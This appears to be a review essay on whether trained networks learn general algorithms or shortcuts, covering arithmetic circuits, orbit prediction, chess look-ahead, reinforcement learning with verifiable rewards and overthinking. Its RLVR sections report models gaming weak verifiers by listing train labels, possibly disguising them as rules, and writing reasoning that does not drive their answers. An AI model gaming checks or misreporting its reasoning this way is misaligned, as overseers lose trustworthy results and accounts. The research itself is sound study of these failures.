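A general algorithm can include memorised parts. Schoolbook addition uses a memorised table of 100 one-digit sums, but it is general because the table and the carrying rule work for numbers of any length. Storing whole sums would take 10,000 entries for numbers below 100 and a million for numbers below 1,000. This suggests two ways to tell a general algorithm from a large set of rules. The algorithm should keep working on longer or rarer inputs, and other tasks that need the same calculation should be able to use the same circuit.

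The older models do badly on the first test. GPT-J answered 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions correctly, with numbers up to 99, but only 23% of those used by Nikankin and colleagues, with numbers up to 300. The comparison is imperfect because Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to their prompts. But they found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and that all three of their models were less accurate with larger numbers even below 100. The Clock algorithm alone doesn't predict this drop below 100, since a dial that repeats every 100 units should work as well for 98 as for 12. Llama3-8B did much better, answering 97% of additions correctly with numbers up to 300.

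Nikankin and colleagues point out that the arithmetic methods people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, which these models cannot do directly when a whole number is one token. A model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to schoolbook addition.

There is also evidence that models reuse neurons and representations across arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it, and the rest also served at least one other operation. In GPT-J, the helix was nearly as useful for subtraction as for addition.

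Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the clearest example of a model reusing an entry from a memorised addition table in different contexts, as an algorithm reuses its parts. Anthropic's researchers found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in academic citations as well as in arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A rule that applied only to prompts like "36 + 59 =" would not have affected the citation.

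In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It learned to do both accurately and used the copied circuits for both. Training can therefore build on a general circuit that is already there, but this experiment doesn't show whether training would have found one unaided, because the researchers supplied it.

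All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far better at mathematics and can often write out intermediate steps, so they may well add numbers differently.

### Shortcuts that earn the training score

A shortcut is a rule that scores well in training without doing the intended task. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. Once the network has learned this rule, the other 5% of photographs provide most of the training signal for learning the animal's shape. If shape is harder to learn, the network may rely on the background for a long time, and would then mistake most cows on beaches for camels.

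Errors on beaches would expose that shortcut, but a shortcut is harder to find in a network that makes almost no errors. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. It predicted the next positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

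The researchers tested how the network generalised from a little new information. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated this on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including one in which the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

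Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics for different parts of the data. The strange formulas show that the network did not apply one law across the samples, but they should not be read as the rules it did apply, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. The comparison model also had an easier task, since it did not have to work out the state of the solar system from a series of positions.

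Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn how the bins are arranged in space. After training, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its token had an R² of only 0.86. With positions this distorted, the network would struggle to compute distances and the forces that depend on them.

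Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the exact coordinates of single planets in simulated elliptical orbits, adding some noise so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from each network's activations.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
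|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a context of two positions, the network represented the force, as a Newtonian calculation would. With 100 positions, it represented the dimensions and direction of the ellipse. This resembles the method of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The longer context also made predictions more accurate, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

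This changes how to read the original result, because a network that fails to learn Newton's law can still use something much better than a collection of special cases. Fitting an ellipse is a compact method that works for every orbit of this kind. If the aim is to predict orbits from noisy positions, it is also better than using Newton's law, and training selected it whenever the network had enough positions to use it. Its limits would show only on other tasks, such as predicting forces, which the training score did not include. Liu and colleagues' measurements show only that information about force or shape is present in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use what it had learned on a new task.

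Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. They then trained the networks further on small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and differently if they lead to different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. For the other four types of network, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

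The networks often seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it frequently got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The log-loss argument would suggest this result. If players pick legal moves at random, the best forecast is the same for two boards with the same legal moves, so distinguishing them doesn't reduce the loss on the next move. The boards may lead to different options later, but a transformer can reread the whole game at each move.

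### Would training select for search?

A network could also find an answer by comparing several options and choosing the best, as a chess program does. AI safety researchers care about this because a system that searches for ways to achieve an internal goal might pursue that goal competently in situations where its developers did not intend it to.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training could favour a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal, provided the task requires complex behaviour and training is biased towards simple solutions. A search procedure with a goal may then be more compact than a list of what to do in each situation. It can also work out the important features of its environment while running, so training does not have to store them all in advance.

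*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, objects that this argument measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how much computation the program needs. Very short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A person writing code might choose a short search program because computer time is plentiful. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation on each input.

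Search then has to compete with methods that need less computation, such as recognising useful patterns in a chess position. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead means evaluating 27,000 positions. The essay argues that any preference gradient descent has for short descriptions is too weak to make up for this, and that training might well produce a loose collection of heuristics. It makes an exception for tasks such as solving random mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Stronger limits on description length, like the one the genome places on evolution, could also favour search.

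John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that some heuristics are general-purpose. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps in finding a route to any address in a city, so a network that has learned it can search for many destinations without checking every street. He also argued that search is recursive. Planning a trip abroad includes planning how to reach the airport, which is another planning problem. A procedure that accepts any goal can handle each part in turn, while a system of fixed responses would need a separate one for each.

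The first argument removes much of the objection about computation, since good heuristics might reduce the number of positions from 27,000 to a few dozen. The second is harder to apply to a single pass through a network, because the network has a fixed number of layers and each level of planning uses some of them. It applies more naturally to a model that can keep writing intermediate steps.

Part of the dispute is over what "search" means. The essay uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth uses it for any general method of solving a broad class of problems. People solving a hard problem often consider only a few options directly and rely on analogies and subproblems for the rest, so they search in Wentworth's sense but barely in the essay's. One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make a small search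 more efficient.

The discussion produced one testable expectation, which concerned AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero combines an explicit search with a policy network that suggests moves. The essay's author expected the policy network to do no searching of its own, but was unsure because the network is trained to imitate the results of the explicit search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

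*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a policy network of this kind from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. The researchers removed the external search, so the network had to choose a move in one pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information.

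The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. The best line in each puzzle was at least three moves long, counting a move by either player as one. They reasoned that if Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

They tested this with activation patching. They altered each puzzle's position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they copied Leela's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 squares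 with no obvious role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The information also has to get from the third move's square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often moves it there. For each position, this head computes 4,096 of the network's roughly 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one number in the head to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. The researchers also trained a simple readout that predicted the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy.

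Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where heuristics were likely to fail, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filtering also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, so the network may have mechanisms specialised for sacrifices.

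A network that follows only one line of play isn't searching through alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looked ahead varied a lot between positions.

This is good evidence against the strong view that gradient descent produces only reactions to the current position, but it is much less of a problem for the essay's main argument. A fifteen-layer network cannot examine thousands of positions one after another, and examining a few sequences of moves is a small search by the essay's standard. The essay's exceptions might also apply to chess tactics, since the weaker network's heuristics failed on these puzzles. And if Leela's network learned by imitating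 an external search, as AlphaZero's did, its training rewarded looking ahead unusually directly, because most networks do not train on the results of a search.

These results also do not establish the general-purpose search that Wentworth describes, because Leela's look-ahead serves only the goal of winning at chess. A stronger test would be to give a network a different goal, such as reaching a particular position, and check whether the same circuit was then used to plan for it.

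A network can look ahead correctly and still choose its move using rules that take less computation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses Jenner and colleagues' methods to test whether look-ahead breaks down in "forgotten" puzzles, where the network fails to keep the correct solution. It attributes these failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

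## Which reasoning does reinforcement learning reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models to use the extra computation that written reasoning gives them, but the verifier usually checks only the final answer. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common only if its answers pass more often than answers the model reaches in other ways.

### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

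A common algorithm for RLVR, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. The verifier gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
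4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training reinforces every token in a correct response equally, even those in a mistaken step whose effect a later mistake cancelled. A habit that makes no difference is about equally common in correct and wrong responses, so over many questions the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But a useless habit that tends to accompany a good method will become more common along with it. If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

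Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out when this process favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. For large groups, with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

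sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

Suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning succeeds 30% of the time. The advantages are then 0.97 for sound reasoning and −0.24 for unsound reasoning, so sound reasoning becomes more common. If unsound reasoning succeeded 95% of the time, the signs would reverse and unsound reasoning would become more common. Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning succeeds more often because pretraining gives models some grasp of logic, but they accept that this assumption can fail when a spurious pattern leads to the right answer.

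The condition also compares averages, which can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose 20% of responses are sound and pass half the time, 10% use a shortcut that always passes, and the rest pass one time in ten. Together, the unsound responses pass 21% of the time, so sound reasoning becomes more common at first. But the shortcut's advantage is about three times as large. As the shortcut spreads, the average reward rises, and once it exceeds 0.5, sound reasoning becomes less common unless it has become more reliable by then.

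### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a rule that captures the pattern. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A verifier that checks whether the answer gives each train the right label accepts the rule "A train is eastbound if it has a red car", but it also accepts "Train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound", which only repeats the labels.

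To tell real rules from lists of names, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other attributes, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the new one.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of them, but the pattern holds without it, since the counts in the paper's table are then 4 and 128. Shortcuts also increased with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The extra reasoning also helped it find real rules, which it did for 8% of the hardest puzzles at low effort and 44% at high.

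A rule is often shorter than a list, which grows with the number of trains, so a preference for short answers would favour the rule here. But finding a rule may mean testing many combinations of attributes, while a list takes no search. The increase in lists with difficulty fits a preference for answers that are easy to find.

Comparing models provides only weak evidence that RLVR causes the shortcuts. None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, produced any shortcuts, but the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced none. Olmo 3.1, a later version with longer RLVR training, produced 13 shortcuts.

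A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy earned reward for labelling the original trains correctly, and the other for labelling them correctly after the renaming. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a noticeable gap. In this one pair of training runs on one benchmark, a weak verifier was therefore enough to produce the shortcut, and a better one prevented it.

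Some of the shortcuts looked like rules but had conditions that named individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also create pressure to conceal the shortcut. That is possible, but a model might write its list as a rule only because the puzzles require that format.

Flaws in the training data can have a similar effect. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths questions whose index numbers were secretly the answers. Reward rose higher than in normal training, but performance collapsed without the hint.

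### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model can also write plausible reasoning that plays no part in producing its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave after the full chain. They average how far these probabilities are from the probability with the full chain. The result is zero if the model would have been just as likely to give that answer without any reasoning.

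Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the stated answer from the reasoning and ask a second model to follow what remains, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. A detailed derivation of an answer the model had already settled on would be sufficient but not causally important, while vague notes that guided the model would be the reverse.

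Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, word sorting and matrix manipulation. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On matrix tasks, the reasoning often shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

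Reasoning can be useful even when its measured causal importance is low, because the measure averages over the whole chain. If the first tenth of a chain determines the answer, the chain scores at most 0.1, even if that tenth was essential. The researchers therefore also trained models to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models that wrote out their reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure was high, written reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points.

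Another experiment suggests that the low scores don't mean reasoning was unnecessary on those tasks. The researchers took eight tasks with both measures near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before RLVR. The examples left out the final answers.

| Approximate result after RLVR | No examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
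| Causal importance | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency | below 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger sets of examples. Useful reasoning would therefore have earned more reward on these tasks, but RLVR did not produce it from the original starting point. This fits Carlsmith's earlier point that gradient descent makes only those improvements that small changes can reach.

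The other fix added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency also improved on a stricter measure that removed any restatement of the question, since a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning.

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

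### Learned checking and backtracking

Rewards for correct answers can also strengthen useful habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after identical training Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

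The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already did all four more often than Llama. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that included backtracking, it improved much more during reinforcement learning and could match Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right answers if they showed the same behaviours. Examples that filled the same space with placeholder text left Llama at about 30–35%, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

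During reinforcement learning, a Llama model that had seen examples of all four habits came to use checking and backtracking more often, and subgoals and working backwards less often. This makes sense for Countdown, where trying many combinations works well because simple arithmetic immediately shows whether an attempt has hit the target. The less common habits still had some use, since each persisted when the examples had paired it with backtracking alone. Later in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried one combination after another. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift towards long trial and error in mathematics, and reports that first training a model to judge solutions made its own solutions shorter and more accurate.

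Gandhi and colleagues identified the behaviours from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model gets its answer. But Yu and colleagues found that the causal importance of written reasoning rose on tasks including Countdown. Together, the results suggest that models rely on the checking and backtracking they learn for this game.

Some evidence suggests that the logic of the reasoning also improves. Wen and colleagues used a second language model to grade the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B throughout RLVR. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO does little to correct these flaws, because the advantages are zero when every response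 in a group is correct.

### Does reinforcement learning create strategies or amplify them?

Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model already does. Yue and colleagues went further in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), arguing that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reason in ways the base model (the model before this training) can already produce. On this view, RLVR makes successful reasoning more frequent but often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's responses could add new patterns of reasoning.

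Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often overtake them when k is large.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

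Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Many of the experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only correct answers whose reasoning their automated grader also accepted, the RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every k up to 1,024. This is a good reason to distrust pass@k at large k, but the comparison involved one pair of models and a grader that makes mistakes. The advantage was less apparent on easier benchmarks and absent on one that includes many physics problems.

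Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that RLVR amplifies existing skills but argue that this can create new abilities. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.002. Raising the success rate per step to 70% increases this to 0.17 and reduces the average number of attempts needed from about 410 to 6. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on each step. Some skills got worse, though, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise when one skill improves and another declines.

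Whether this counts as creating an ability depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails in 128 attempts. In the five-step example, the base model would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, so it is hard to say that it lacks the ability. With 20 steps, its chance of success would be about 3 in 100 billion per attempt, which in practice is no different from lacking the ability. In both cases, however, the trained model still uses the same kinds of step as before. Wen and colleagues mention a study that reported new reasoning patterns after RLVR, but also a loss in pass@k.

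*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of a response has to change to produce the improvement from RLVR. RLVR had raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers generated each response with the base model while running the trained model alongside it. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement.

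The base model could therefore write most of a good solution. But 4% of an average response of 6,200 tokens is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Starting the response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%, and the later choices added 5.2 points. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the effect of those later choices.

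The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of amplification, in which RLVR only makes the base model's most likely responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce this effect directly, with a sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already assigns high probability. The method helped on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME under the same length limit. So RLVR had changed which options the model tended to choose at certain points, even though the base model could continue from those options.

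The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of RLVR's gain in accuracy is therefore possible without losing as much diversity.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies individual steps and habits the model already has, though it can combine them into new solutions. Most of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they don't rule out new kinds of steps after much longer training.

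### When is sound reasoning the cheapest route to reward?

Sound reasoning competes with anything else that earns the reward, including guesses, shortcuts and answers the model can produce without written steps. How often guessing works depends on the answer format. A random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question, a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and one time in a thousand on AIME. If sound reasoning is right 60% of the time, it beats guessing by only 10 percentage points on true-or-false questions but by almost 60 on AIME.

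Reinforcement learning gives no extra reward for written steps if the model can reach the answer in a single pass, even when the answer is hard to guess, and any length penalty would lower the reward for writing them. In Countdown, written attempts help because the model can check each one against the target before it answers. A developer could look for such tasks by training one model with written reasoning and one without, as Yu and colleagues did, and keeping the tasks on which written reasoning helps.

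The model must also produce sound reasoning often enough for training to reward it. Suppose each training step samples 1,000 responses. A method that appears in one response in 100 would turn up about ten times per step, while one that appears in one in a million would turn up about once in 1,000 steps. Longer training or more samples would make the rarer method easier to find, but also rare shortcuts. This may be why the shortcut in the train puzzles appeared only halfway through training, and why Olmo 3.1 used it but Olmo 3 did not. A few examples of good reasoning make the sound method specifically more likely to appear.

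Making the model more capable may not help if the verifier accepts a shortcut, because sound reasoning that succeeds 90% of the time earns less reward than a list of train names that always passes. Renaming the trains reduces the list's reward to zero without making the rule harder to find. The fix was easy because the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and could state exactly which changes a real rule should survive. A developer would find it much harder to specify such a test for an essay or a business plan.

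## Do reasoning models spend computation where it pays?

Developers train reasoning models, mostly with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Every token costs users money and adds to their waiting time, but a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't account for either.

### When another step is worth its cost

Under the resource-rational standard, a model should take another step of thought only if the expected gain outweighs the computation it uses. To apply this test, we need to value tokens in the same units as the gain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a hypothetical model's accuracy rises with the length of its thinking as follows.

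| Thinking tokens | Accuracy | Net score at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | Net score at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 3,000 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

At the higher price, the model should stop after 2,000 tokens, because the third thousand adds 0.03 and costs 0.05. At the lower price, it should continue to 3,000. A model that judges one step at a time can stop too early. If a proof takes 2,000 tokens and half a proof is worth nothing, the model won't spend the first thousand, even when the whole proof is worth more than it costs.

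Resource-rational explanations are hard to refute because they depend on the assumed penalty per token. But some uses of tokens are mistakes under any positive penalty. For example, the fourth thousand tokens in the table add nothing. A model with a fixed token budget also loses points if it uses tokens on a question worth 1 point when they would have earned 10 points elsewhere.

### Do models economise without a price on tokens?

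In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that resource rationality emerges in language models even when the reward does not penalize computation. They gave four models puzzles in which two of several on/off variables determine an output. Each model receives the logical rule, such as AND, and a list of trials showing every variable and the output, and must work out which two variables matter.

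A model can check each pair of variables in turn against the trials, or it can go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. The second method requires keeping track of every pair that is still possible, rather than one pair at a time.

The 3,000 puzzles covered ten logical rules. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 variables, so there were 3 to 120 pairs to consider. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. The exceptions were XOR, where the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite, XNOR. On these rules, DeepSeek's models shifted less and the Qwen models almost never used elimination.

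Hu and colleagues explain the exception by how quickly elimination narrows the possibilities. Eight variables form 28 pairs. If four variables are on in a trial and so is the output, 6 pairs remain possible under AND and 16 under XOR. But elimination is quicker under AND only if the model starts with the trials whose output is on. Most AND trials have an "off" output, which leaves 22 pairs in this example, so the average trial eliminates more pairs under XOR (about 14) than under AND (about 9).

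The shift is evidence that models adapt their strategy to the problem, but much weaker evidence that they weigh a strategy's benefits against the computation it takes, mainly because Hu and colleagues did not work out which strategy was best for each puzzle. By their analysis, the two strategies take similar amounts of computation in the worst case. A direct test would be to instruct a model to use each strategy on the same puzzles, then check whether, when given no instruction, it chooses elimination where elimination saves tokens or improves accuracy.

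The numbers of pairs and trials also predict the strategy only weakly. A statistical model based on both numbers and their interaction had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess. Labeling errors may account for some of this weakness, because another language model labeled the strategies by reading the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of the 100 responses checked.

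Instruction-tuned models, which developers fine-tune to follow requests, also shifted to elimination. The shift therefore doesn't seem to require the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. It could come from worked solutions in the training text.

Response length gives some evidence, independent of the labels, that the models save computation. It grew roughly linearly with the number of variables, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect how well a model's attention can keep track of intermediate results, rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

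### Thinking past the answer

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured where models would have done best to stop thinking. They let models finish their chains of thought, cut each chain at many points, and sampled 16 answers from each shortened version. Across six models and four groups of problems, the models wrote 64.3% of their thinking tokens after accuracy first peaked. Answers from the full chains were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best cuts.

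The share of redundant tokens was highest on MATH, at 78.8%, compared with 57.2% on the harder AIME problems. The loss of accuracy was only 1.8 points on MATH but 17 points on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

These losses are probably overstated, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If a chain's true accuracy is 50% at each of 30 cuts, and each cut gets 16 answers, the highest estimate will average about 75%, so accuracy will appear to fall by 25 points even though nothing has changed. The effect is small when accuracy is close to 100%, which may be part of why MATH shows so little harm. The GPQA figure should also be treated with caution because *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones.

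Stronger evidence suggests that much of the thinking is redundant. Guan and colleagues found that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

Thinking that turns out to be redundant may still have been worth doing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, every thousand tokens deducts 0.05 points, and a 500-token check corrects an error in 5% of answers. The check gains 0.05 points on average and loses 0.025, so it is worth making even though it changes nothing 95% of the time. But useful checks would raise accuracy on average, and in some later parts of the reasoning chains that Guan and colleagues studied, accuracy fell more often than it rose.

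### Dividing effort between problems

Models tend to write more on harder problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that five reasoning models wrote longer chains on the visual puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were modest (0.16–0.30). On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, which suggests that some people gave up early, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

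Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the data can't show whether a particular model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one. The contrast was also less clear in a relational reasoning task, where one of two analyses found that successful attempts were longer for models too. Even if the pattern is general, it is compatible with a reward that ignores length, since under such a reward the best choice for a model is to write another 5,000 tokens even if they offer only a 1% chance of success.

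That defence doesn't work when several problems share a budget, because tokens used on one can't be used on the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see how many points each problem was worth and answer in any order.

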